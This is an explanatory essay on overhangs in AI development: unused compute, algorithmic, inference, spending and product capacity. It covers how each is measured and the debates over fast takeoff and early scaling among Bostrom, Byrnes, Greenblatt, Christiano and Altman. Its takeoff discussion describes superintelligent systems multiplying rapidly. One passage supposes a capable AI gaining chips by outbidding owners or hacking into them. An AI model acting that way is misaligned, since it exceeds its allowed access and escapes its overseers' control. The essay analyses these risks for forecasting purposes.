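# Hardware, Algorithmic and Inference Overhangs in AI Development

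## What an overhang is and how it is measured

In debates about artificial intelligence, an *overhang* is a stock of unused capacity that could quickly turn into more capable AI systems, or into many more of them. For example, a company might spend years trying to write a program that can do a bookkeeper's work on a single computer, while a thousand computers sit idle in its warehouse. On the day the program works, the staff could copy it onto every machine, and the company would have a thousand bookkeepers by evening. If the program had worked when the company owned only two computers, it would have had two bookkeepers and some years to get used to them.

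The size of the stock (a thousand machines), the event that unlocks it (a working program) and the speed of use all matter here. Copying a program takes an afternoon, but if the machines were in crates on another continent, the bookkeepers would arrive over months, and the company would have time to notice the first ten's mistakes.

Much of the interest in overhangs comes from a worry about how abruptly AI might pass human ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "hardware overhang" in discussing this worry in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Human-level AI* means, roughly, a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from about that level to far beyond it. Forecasters differ on when takeoff starts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to let AI development run, follows the AI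 Futures Project, a forecasting group, in measuring takeoff from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to an AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

### Compute and what it buys

*Compute* is the computing power that AI runs on, including specialised chips and the data centres and electricity they need. Developers use it mainly for training and inference. *Training* makes a model by running enormous amounts of text or other data through a network and adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, until its outputs are good. *Inference* is running the finished model, for instance to answer someone's message. A developer trains a given model more or less once, then runs it for as long as people want to use it.

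Compute is measured in floating point operations, or FLOP. Filan (2024), in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, describes a floating point operation as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. *Training compute* is the total number of these operations used to make a model, and *inference compute* is the number used to run it. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and it doesn't determine the total on its own, because slower chips can perform as many operations as faster ones if they run for longer.

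Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a worked example of the compute used in one training run. The run took 2,500 chip-days on the V100, an Nvidia chip rated at 125 trillion FLOP per second. The chips averaged only about 30% of that speed, so the total was 2,500 × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 trillion × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Those 2,500 chip-days could be 2,500 chips for a day or 25 chips for a hundred days. For this reason, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) separates two kinds of *compute cap*, or legal limit on compute. One limits total operations and the other limits the hardware that someone may own or use. Researchers under a hardware limit can run their machines for longer to do more operations.

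Because the numbers are so large, people usually measure overhangs in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. It also helps to convert an overhang into months of growth at the usual rate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a 2022 estimate that training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. A tenfold increase is a bit more than three doublings, so a stock of chips that would permit a training run ten times larger than today's largest holds about twenty months of growth. The worry is that somebody could use up that growth in three months.

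Hardware is only part of what makes models better. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance, and it improves as researchers find better network designs and training methods. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some chosen date. For example, using invented round numbers, a developer spends $100 million on a training run at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which buys 10²⁵ FLOP of physical compute. Since the chosen date, researchers have found methods that reach the same performance with a tenth of the operations. The run's effective compute is therefore 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount the old methods would have needed to reach the same performance. If the largest run at the chosen date used 10²⁴ FLOP, effective compute has grown by two orders of magnitude, one from more physical compute and one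 from better methods.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) divides the path from spending to performance into two conversions. Hardware price performance determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much performance those operations produce. Capacity can go unused at each point, as unspent money, chips not yet used for AI, or undiscovered methods.

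Estimates of effective compute depend on how performance is measured and on the size of the model. Epoch AI defines effective compute, for its forecasting model, as the physical compute a developer would need to reach a given level of performance without the algorithmic progress. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering does no better on the standard test of predicting the next word of a text, but it does better on many real tasks. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needs less compute than the older design it replaced, and the saving varies with model size. A figure such as "ten times more efficient" is therefore specific to a test and an approximate scale, and claims of several orders of magnitude of undiscovered efficiency need the same qualifications.

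### The varieties of overhang

| Overhang | The stock | What unlocks it | How fast someone could use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware, running sense | Chips able to run many copies of a human-level AI once it exists | Software that works | As fast as owners can free the chips and copy the model onto them |
| Hardware, training sense | Chips that would allow much larger training runs now | A decision to train something much larger, or the end of a limit on doing so | The time it takes to gather and connect the chips, plus the length of the run |
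| Algorithmic | Efficiency gains that existing chips would already support | A discovery, or wide adoption of an old one | Quickly after the discovery; nobody knows how long the discovery takes |
| Spending | Money that its owners could move into AI | A change of mind, perhaps after a striking demonstration | Months or years when chips are scarce |
| Inference | The chips that trained a model | The end of training | Almost at once |

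Hardware described as "unused" is nearly always in use for something else. According to Epoch AI, the top AI labs do not use most of the world's AI compute. Likely uses of the rest include smaller developers' language models, models that anyone can download, and systems for images, biology and recommendations. The size of a hardware overhang therefore depends on whose chips one counts. A lab that wants to train on chips it does not own has to rent them, buy out the current users or wait for new ones, though a government could perhaps requisition them. Epoch also expects that the top labs' share could rise within a few years, because OpenAI and Anthropic grew their compute faster than the industry as a whole in 2025 (OpenAI's grew around fourfold). A larger share would leave less compute elsewhere for those labs to acquire.

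Algorithmic overhang is the hardest of these to measure, since it consists partly of things nobody has thought of yet. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this vocabulary developed, uses an example from outside AI to argue that it can be very large. The entry cites a 2010 report by a council of science advisers to the US president, on a standard production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. The 1988 hardware could have supported the whole algorithmic gain if anyone had known how, which makes it an overhang, but people took fifteen years to find it, at an average rate of roughly one doubling a year. The example covers only one problem, and it shows that an overhang can be large but not how quickly it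 would be used.

If AI systems did the research to improve AI algorithms, and the improved systems found the next improvement sooner, progress could become very fast even with a fixed or slowly growing stock of chips. Forecasters call this a *software intelligence explosion*, and it would depend on algorithmic overhang.

A spending overhang works fast only where there is also a hardware overhang, because an owner can move money in a day but still needs chips to buy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that even companies with budgets in the billions had to wait months or years for large orders of compute. Chips were scarce then, and the wait would be shorter if factories had spare capacity. Without a hardware overhang, a sudden increase in spending mostly raises the price of existing chips and pays for factories that open later.

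The inference overhang results from how developers train models. To answer, a model passes its input through the network, which engineers call a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. According to Epoch AI, the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass for the usual kind of network, so processing a word takes about three times as many operations in training as in use. The volume of training data has a larger effect. A training run processes more text in a few months than a person could read in many lifetimes, and hardware that can do that can also run a great many copies of the trained model at once. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that if the bottleneck is the computing power needed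 to build AIs, rather than to run them, the end of training frees a large amount of hardware to run many fast copies.

Working out how many copies of a model can run takes a separate calculation. Dividing the available FLOP by the FLOP each copy needs is not enough, because generating text also strains a chip's memory and the links between chips (interconnect). Epoch AI has therefore published an index that compares inference hardware on memory and interconnect as well as on FLOP per second.

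The inference overhang overlaps with the hardware overhang in its running sense, but it covers only the developer's own training hardware, which the developer controls and has already wired together. The running sense covers every chip in the world that someone could divert, including chips their owners plan to use for something else.

A *pause* is a halt to training more capable models, whether or not chip production also stops. The hardware stock, in both senses, grows during a pause if factories keep shipping chips, but not if they close.

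### One word, several meanings

People who use the word often skip these distinctions. *Hardware overhang* (2018), a short page by AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, uses the word in the running sense. In its description, enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software, so as soon as there is one such system, there are probably a large number. The page also describes the opposite case, in which the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so the first powerful AI would be costly and would stay rare for a while.

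A different usage, common on AI safety forums, concerns training models. In this sense, there is a compute overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. The compute that matters is what one lab could obtain, so the world's total supply of chips is relevant only as far as that lab can access it.

Other writers use "overhang" for a gap that appears only after the first human-level AI exists. That system will probably have an inefficient design, and the overhang is the difference between the compute that went into it and the compute that a better design, found soon afterwards, would need. One can also express the gap as the extra ability that better methods would get from the same compute. This is algorithmic overhang, measured from the date of the first human-level AI.

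One of these quantities can be large while another is zero. Suppose that one developer controls all the world's AI chips, a million of them, and uses every one in a single training run, and that factories cannot deliver more for a year. The run produces the first human-level AI. The overhang in the training sense is zero throughout, because the developer has no additional chips with which to scale up. Now suppose that one copy of the finished model needs twenty chips. After the run, the developer can use the same million chips to run fifty thousand copies. In AI Impacts' sense the overhang is large, and it built up while the overhang in the training sense was zero. The example does not determine the gap between the first design and better ones. If a better design would need a tenth of the compute, the gap is one order of magnitude, and if the first design happened to be close to the best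 possible, there is hardly any gap.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose that the largest training run uses 1% of the available chips, and that scaling it up a hundredfold, to use all of them, would produce human-level AI. Suppose also that this AI tries out so many possibilities before each answer that a single copy uses every chip. Then there is an overhang of two orders of magnitude in the training sense but none in the running sense, because only one copy can run at a time.

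A compute overhang can be absent in one sense of the term and present in another, and a remedy for one kind may do nothing about another. For example, a developer that trains on every chip it can find has removed the overhang in the training sense, but when training ends, a lot of hardware will be free to run copies of the model.

"Overhang" is also used more vaguely to mean that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Taken literally, this claim is nearly empty unless the speaker specifies how good the methods are, because good enough methods would need very little hardware. A more useful question is how likely someone is to reach human-level AI before training runs reach the size they could quickly be scaled up to. That might happen because today's methods turn out to be enough with only moderately more compute, or because an insight that researchers have a realistic chance of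 finding makes them enough. People who accept this whole framework can still disagree widely about how likely each of these is.

In its loosest sense, "overhang" covers almost any resource that is ready to use. Newman (2026), in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, applies the word to conditions before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to designs better suited to AI. Vast amounts of digital text were available for training, and most office work had already moved onto computers, where software could reach it. Newman estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. If that is anywhere near right, most of the capacity consists of chips that did not exist in 2022, so the unused resource was largely the ability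 to make chips, which takes much longer to put to use than idle chips would.

### Capability overhang and product overhang

In 2026 a similar phrase became common in business talk, and it refers to something else. Fortune (2026) reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had heard "capability overhang" again and again at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the distance between the abilities of AI tools and the use that an ordinary person makes of them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), from the same month, has a slightly different gap, between what the systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. (Someone could use a tool to the full and still gain little.)

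OpenAI measures the gap by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates while it works towards an answer. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. OpenAI's average employee uses fifteen times as many as the typical Plus subscriber. Among active users on the plan for large companies, 19% had never used data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning.

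These figures compare users with one another and do not show how far anyone is from the limit of what the model can do. OpenAI concedes this in a footnote, calling the measure an imperfect proxy, and argues that the true gap is larger. That may be so, but a median user who mostly wants recipes and help with letters may be missing very little, and a heavy user may simply have harder work to do. OpenAI also has a product to sell. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), suspects that the company talks of such a gap to avoid admitting that it lacks "clear product-market fit", that is, a product that people plainly want. Evans's objection concerns the cause of the gap. The ability goes unused whether people have not learned how to use it or the product does not suit them.

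A *product overhang* exists when a model can do something but nobody has built the product that lets it. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, explains the idea in a Platformer interview, *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. When he joined Anthropic in September 2024, coding products mostly finished the line a programmer was typing. He built a simple prototype in a couple of days, and 20% of Anthropic's engineers used the first version on the day he released it internally. This is his own account, and the first users worked for the company that made the model, so the evidence is not independent. Still, in his account, the product quickly made more of the model's ability usable without a new model or new chips.

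The border with algorithmic overhang is blurry in cases like that one, since better software around a model can raise what it achieves with the same compute. A reasonable test is whether the change makes the system able to do more or gets more people to use what it could already do. In the latter case, the speed of adoption depends on human habits. Cherny compares AI to the tractor, which was invented in the 1890s but did not outnumber horses in the United States until the 1960s, though he thinks AI is going through the same process far faster.

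Closing a capability overhang could reduce a hardware overhang. OpenAI notes that seven times the reasoning requires seven times the compute. If a large share of ordinary users started working the way the heaviest users do, they would fill chips that might otherwise have been free for something new, and a developer with a much better model would have to turn some of those customers away before running it.

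## The view that unused capacity will make human-level AI arrive suddenly

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, made the case for a sudden arrival in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They supposed that computers keep getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence proves very hard to write. By the time somebody writes it, there is far more hardware than is needed to run it, which they called a "computing overhang". The AI population could soon exceed the human population, and each AI might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person.

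The amount of unused capacity depends on how late the software arrives. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years, and the software arrives twenty years after a company could first have afforded the hardware for one copy. The price has then halved ten times, so the same budget pays for about a thousand copies. On this view, slow progress on software isn't very reassuring, because each year without a breakthrough makes the eventual breakthrough bigger.

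### Bostrom's ratio

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives the worry a general form:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, whether from its developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. *Recalcitrance* is roughly the effort needed for each further unit of ability. Nobody has units for either quantity, so the formula is useful for organising an argument but not for making a forecast.

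An overhang temporarily lowers recalcitrance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project puts in 100 units of effort a year and each point of ability takes 50 units, so the system gains two points a year. The project then gets access to enough idle chips for 20 more points, which take only one unit each because the staff just have to copy the program onto the chips. Those 20 points take about ten weeks. Once the chips are all in use, each point takes 50 units again, and the system goes back to gaining two points a year. So an overhang by itself produces one jump, about as large as the unused capacity allows.

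A runaway process also requires an increase in optimisation power, the effort spent improving the system. If the new copies do AI research and raise the total effort from 100 units to 1,000, the system gains 20 points a year even after all the idle chips are in use. Bostrom defines "crossover" as the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. A hardware overhang could make crossover happen much earlier, because the spare chips could run thousands of copies of one capable AI researcher.

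Bostrom considers hardware, content and algorithms separately. Muehlhauser and Salamon described the hardware case. Content means the knowledge a system can draw on, and people have already written down an enormous amount of it. A system that learns to read as well as a person could go through the world's libraries and the internet at machine speed, and its ability would jump without any change to its design.

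Algorithmic progress could produce a jump if programmers solve every other problem long before they find one key insight. Bostrom imagines a system that combines a set of specialised techniques with a general reasoner. While the reasoner is the weaker part, improving it does nothing for the system's performance, because the specialised techniques always give better answers. Once the reasoner overtakes them, further improvements to it directly raise the system's performance. An observer who watched only the overall performance would see a long plateau and then a steep climb.

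LessWrong's wiki entry on computing overhang gives a reason to think that the stock of unused algorithmic improvements is large. Evolution shaped human thinking to suit our ancestors' needs, and engineers designing a mind can take a different route. This is a reason to expect that better algorithms than the brain's exist, but not that anyone will find them quickly.

Bostrom concluded that a slow takeoff, lasting decades or longer, was unlikely. He took seriously the possibility of one lasting days or even minutes.

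### Why large training runs weakened the premise

The hardware argument works only if software is the last requirement to be met. If hardware is the last, there will be no spare machines to run copies of the first human-level AI.

In 2012 it was reasonable to expect that the hardware for human-level AI would be ready before the software. Deep learning, the method behind today's models, made this less plausible because a model learns its skills in training and programmers don't write them by hand. More compute generally produces a better model, so the quality of the software depends partly on compute. A lab with a good training method still has to pay for the training run, and a lab with a worse method and ten times the chips may reach human-level AI first. Labs therefore have a reason to scale up as soon as they can afford to, and the first human-level model would probably come from a run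 that already used much of the compute one developer could get.

Discovering algorithms may also depend on compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from a handful of changes that help more at larger training scales. If that's right, someone who tested such a change on a small machine would see little benefit, and methods would tend to improve as experiments get bigger. Decades of hardware gains would then be less likely to go unused because of a single missing insight. Epoch's suggestion is specific to the present kind of model.

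The content overhang has also worked out differently from how Bostrom imagined it, with a system first learning to read and then reading everything. Language models learned to read by reading a large part of the available text, long before anyone could call them human-level, so developers used much of it early and in public.

None of this removes the inference overhang, since the training hardware is still there when training ends. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, on the If Anyone Builds It site, that takeoff could be fast even if the first system needs a significant fraction of the world's computing power to run. It might still be smart enough to find new algorithms and chip designs, which would soon lead to a thousand smarter-than-human AIs, each thinking thousands of times faster than we do. They expect so much room for improvement because a modern data centre uses as much electricity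 as a small city, while a human runs on about as much as a large light bulb.

The comparison with the brain shows that much better efficiency is physically possible, but not how much of the gain is available on existing chips. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, a LessWrong post arguing that brains are already reasonably efficient, guesses that software alone could provide one to three orders of magnitude before progress has to wait for slow and expensive hardware changes. The commenter worries about a gain of roughly a hundredfold over six to twelve months, rather than the gain of more than ten-thousandfold in the first few days that some stories describe. The commenter also thinks the post proves too much, because an argument that rules out sudden jumps in general should also have ruled out humans pulling far ahead of chimpanzees.

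### Byrnes's low-compute paradigm

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, accepts that software doesn't come last for large language models (LLMs), but he expects it to come last for whatever replaces them. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) ("foom" is slang for a very rapid rise to superintelligence), he argues that LLMs lack a fairly simple core of intelligence, and that developers have been making up for it with enormous amounts of compute and engineering. His test of the missing ability is whether an AI could, with no human help, write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of revenue a year. He doesn't think any amount of further training will enable LLMs to do that.

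His main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, and he thinks it's more or less one uniform learning algorithm. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit into a rather small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design, unmodified. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program that does what the cortex does. So a powerful learning algorithm exists that people are looking for but haven't found.

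Byrnes guesses that, with this algorithm, training human-level AI and running it at human speed would each take something like one gaming graphics card. This would put training at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of his reference point for LLMs in 2022, GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In practice he expects researchers to use perhaps ten data-centre chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks. If so, the hardware overhang is already gigantic in both senses, and he expects enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs to exist when the first one appears.

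Byrnes also thinks very little work separates the first impressive system of this kind from superintelligence, which he describes as figuring things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all domains. He estimates 0 to 30 person-years of research, in contrast to the millions of person-years in AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He thinks LLMs quickly gained a lot of ability by imitating human text but are then limited by human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to learn from nothing, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. The same methods that get such a system to human level should take it further with more training, more simulated neurons and more speed. If researchers get stuck, they can consult about 100,000 neuroscience papers on the brain's smaller tricks, which he calls a "neuroscience overhang".

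In terms of Bostrom's ratio, people who expect an LLM-driven explosion usually assume that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AI systems doing research will raise optimisation power even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once the right paradigm appears, so takeoff would be sharp (he says zero to two years) even if AI systems did none of the research.

An obvious objection is that somebody should have found such a profitable algorithm already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare. His examples of ideas that arrived later than they could have include wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. These aren't very persuasive, since nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on improving suitcases, as companies are on AI. The cortex is better evidence, but it only establishes that the algorithm exists. His graphics card estimate needs a separate argument,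 which rests largely on his own opinions about what the brain computes.

### The reply that weak versions come first

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, replied under *Foom & Doom 1* that a weaker version of any new paradigm would come before the complete one. He thinks developers would probably combine it with LLMs, and that it would first be useful at massive scale. He expects someone to use a large cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He thinks the slow step is improving algorithms from a thousand times less efficient than the brain to equally efficient.

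Greenblatt also disputes the Go analogy. He estimates that AlphaZero gained about 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill for every tenfold increase in compute. On that basis, getting from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more compute. He expects AI that matches top human experts to gain only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If "strongly superhuman" means three standard deviations above the best human, going from the best human to that level would take about 300 times more compute.

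How hard it is to scale up by a factor of 300 depends on the starting point. If the first human-level system trains on one gaming card, a small company could buy 300 of them, but if it needs one of the largest clusters in the world, nobody can multiply that by 300 quickly. Most of the disagreement about speed is therefore about how much compute the first working version needs. Greenblatt himself notes that scaling up could be fairly fast if the big LLM data centres are still available, so the LLM boom may be creating the overhang for whatever replaces LLMs.

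Byrnes replies that the weak versions will exist but won't impress anyone. He argues that a half-finished brain-like system wouldn't do anything LLMs can't already do, so it would attract little money or attention until it was nearly complete. Another commenter objected that evolution improves things in small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared, though the commenter granted that one part might supply most of the value. Someone else compared the problem to building a steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder machines, but a person who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in. That route is possible, but the comparison is no reason to think researchers will take it, since they can also start from a crude design that works and improve it, as they have with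 LLMs.

A "new paradigm" can also be a bigger or smaller break with the present one. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander arranges the history of AI as a family tree, running from the neural networks of the 1950s through modern deep learning (2010) and the transformer (2017) to chatbots and reasoning models. He argues that human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. If the new paradigm branches off only after deep learning, it may well need a lot of compute, as deep learning does, which would make Greenblatt's picture more likely. Byrnes's view requires a paradigm that branches off much earlier.

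Another reply, which Byrnes attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that weaker AI systems will already be using the spare resources when a stronger one arrives, leaving few idle chips to take over and few easy profits. Byrnes doesn't think this helps much, because a much more capable system could still get hold of a chip that is running a mediocre AI, by outbidding its owner or hacking into it.

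### What would count against the view

People who expect human-level AI to arrive suddenly because of the original argument would have reason to change their minds if the necessary hardware came after the software. The clearest sign would be that the first human-level AI came out of one of the largest training runs ever made, was expensive to run, and became cheaper over years. That wouldn't refute Muehlhauser and Salamon, whose claim was about what happens if software is late, but it would mean that their scenario hadn't happened.

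Byrnes says he would be wrong if LLMs scaled to superintelligence, and he expects to find out "quite soon". He would also be wrong if a new paradigm did impressive things that were clearly on the way to human-level AI but then stayed short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, since he can't think of a bottleneck that would cause this. A new paradigm that first became useful only on a huge cluster would undermine his compute estimate.

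Years of steady, visible progress in LLMs are much weaker evidence. Byrnes expects the new paradigm to stay obscure until shortly before it becomes overwhelming, so the world just before a sudden arrival would look much like a world where no such paradigm exists. He expects it to arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", and for most of that time, seeing no sign of it would be only weak evidence against his view.

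## The view that scaling early prevents an overhang

Some people who worry about powerful AI arriving suddenly want developers to use up spare capacity early. If companies train larger models as soon as they are useful, nobody will have many idle chips to use on a breakthrough, and each system will be only somewhat better than the last. This view comes mainly from Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2021, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who made it part of the company's stated plan.

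Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of any extremely powerful AI first. He expected the worse version to be nearly as useful and to transform the economy before the better one arrived. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. This would still be fast by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while doubling takes about 23 years at 3% growth. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

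He applied similar reasoning to overhangs in Christiano (2023), *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Some critics thought he should never have helped to develop it, because it makes AI more profitable and so speeds up dangerous work. He replied that without it people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be more abrupt once they noticed. He also argued that slower scaling now would mean faster scaling later, from a lower level of spending. He would rather the first training runs to produce transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a company that can raise at most $100 billion could then scale up only tenfold rather than a hundredfold.

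Altman made his version of the argument in February 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Of four futures, in which AGI comes soon or late and takeoff is slow or fast, he thought the safest was AGI soon with a slow takeoff, partly because an earlier AGI would probably leave less of a compute overhang. He didn't claim that sooner is better in itself. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an outside reconstruction of his reasoning, argues that a late AGI with an equally slow takeoff would be safer but less likely.

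The combined argument needs five premises:

1. Before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build slightly weaker ones that are nearly as useful.
2. Developers who scale up as soon as larger models are useful leave little room for a sudden increase later.
3. Scaling up early doesn't add much to the stock of chips that exists when human-level AI arrives.
4. A year with systems close to human level is worth much more than a year now.
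5. Companies and governments will use the extra time well, and will slow down together if they have to.

Altman and Christiano don't spell out the premise about the stock of chips, but the argument fails without it.

### Whether weaker systems matter before stronger ones arrive

In a chat that goes through *Takeoff speeds* almost line by line, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepts that a weaker version nearly always comes first, but thinks it may make very little difference to the world. He argues that the first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did, but that was of no practical use. Chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design, but they haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, while AI developers will be selecting for it. Yudkowsky thinks the case still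 shows that a small design change can open up a very wide range of abilities at once, and that AI developers might come across such a change too.

His objection about money is the most relevant to overhangs. The slightly worse system may not persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling. If the board waits for an exciting result, spending jumps when it arrives, even though the technology improved smoothly up to then.

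Byrnes adds in *Foom & Doom 1* that progress can be smooth only if some ingredient is slow to supply. Compute is an obvious candidate for LLMs, because factories take years to build and a tenfold larger run needs about ten times as many chip-hours. The premise is therefore fairly strong for LLMs, whose weaker generations were useful and attracted investment. It is much weaker for the kind of AI that Byrnes expects, which would need few chips and would not impress anyone until it was nearly finished.

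### Whether early scaling uses up the stock

Altman's claim about compute confused several LessWrong readers who commented on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. One pointed out that if AGI comes very soon, companies won't yet have scaled training runs as far as they can, so the training overhang will be large. Another thought Altman had cheaper hardware in mind, because if everyone put off AGI for ten years, chips might improve so much that it could run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

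The two readings differ because AGI can arrive in ten years for different reasons. Developers might work on it the whole time and need ten years, or stop for ten years and then build it almost at once. Developers who keep scaling use much of the new hardware as it arrives. "Shorter timelines" are therefore a poor measure of how much of the available compute developers are already using, which is what matters to the argument.

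Companies haven't always scaled as soon as it was useful. Christiano thinks ChatGPT had such a large effect because few people had realized how good OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 already was. This was the kind of abrupt correction he wants to avoid. ChatGPT also drew a great deal of money into AI, which is a problem for the premise about chips.

### Two worlds, with fixed and with growing chip supply

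Suppose that human-level AI needs a training run of 4,096 units of compute and that today's largest run uses 1 unit. Suppose also that all the world's AI chips together could support a run of 100 units today, and that this figure doubles every year. These numbers are invented, and the example doesn't account for improvements in algorithms.

In the early world, developers start now and quadruple their largest run each year, roughly the historical rate. They reach 4,096 units in year 6. In the late world, they start in year 5 and multiply the run by sixteen each year, because money and chips are already available. They reach 4,096 units in year 8.

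If chip supply grows the same way in both worlds, Altman and Christiano are right about the overhang. When human-level AI arrives, the early world has chips for a run of 6,400 units and the late world has chips for 25,600. Developers in the late world can therefore make a bigger jump straight afterwards, or run four times as many copies of the model. The early world also has more warning, because two years pass between a run one-sixteenth of the required size and the full run, compared with one year in the late world.

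Now suppose that factories respond to demand, so that two years after developers start to scale, the stock of chips begins to more than double each year.

| | Starts in year 0 | Starts in year 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-level AI arrives | Year 6 | Year 8 |
| Notice, from one-sixteenth of the run to the full run | 2 years | 1 year |
| Chips at arrival, supply always doubling | 6,400 | 25,600 |
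| Chips at arrival, supply tripling after the response | 32,400 | 38,400 |
| Chips at arrival, supply quadrupling after the response | 102,400 | 51,200 |

The early world loses its advantage because its factories have four years of faster growth before human-level AI arrives, compared with one year in the late world. The two worlds' stocks are equal when the faster rate is about 3.2-fold a year (the cube root of 32). Above that rate, early scaling brings human-level AI sooner and with a larger overhang, though it still gives more notice.

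Newman estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, which works out at more than fourfold a year. That is above the break-even rate in the example, but the comparison is inconclusive because nobody knows how fast capacity would have grown if companies had scaled more slowly, and the break-even rate depends on the other assumptions. Scaling could plausibly speed up this growth. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe a loop in which better AI automates more tasks, which attracts investment and speeds up hardware progress, and cheaper compute then makes AI better still.

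Christiano and a critic tried to estimate part of this effect in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The critic thought ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano first called this unreasonable, but was probably happy to agree once it was clear that the critic meant $10 billion out of a yearly total of $200–500 billion. He guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed 8 to 16. The critic worried more about the race ChatGPT had started between Google and Microsoft, which an estimate in weeks doesn't fully capture. Both sets of figures are guesses from early 2023, before most of the investment had happened.

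Altman is the standard example of the problem. One LessWrong commenter asked why someone worried about a compute overhang would raise money for AI chip manufacturing, and suspected that Altman was using the overhang argument to justify what he already wanted to do. The sums later grew, and *Tech CEOs marvel — and worry — about Sam Altman's dizzying race* (2025) put OpenAI's deals for that year, including chip deals with AMD and Nvidia, at about $1 trillion.

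Even if OpenAI uses the new chips as soon as they arrive, as a defender could say it will, this removes the overhang only in the training sense, because the same chips can later run copies of a human-level model.

### What a later year is worth

Even if early scaling makes takeoff slower, society loses time now. Christiano estimated this trade-off in an exchange with Conjecture, an AI safety company. He thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year, because investment, chip production and the training of researchers also take time. Society would then lose a year now and gain half a year later, so it would break even if a later year were worth twice as much as a year now.

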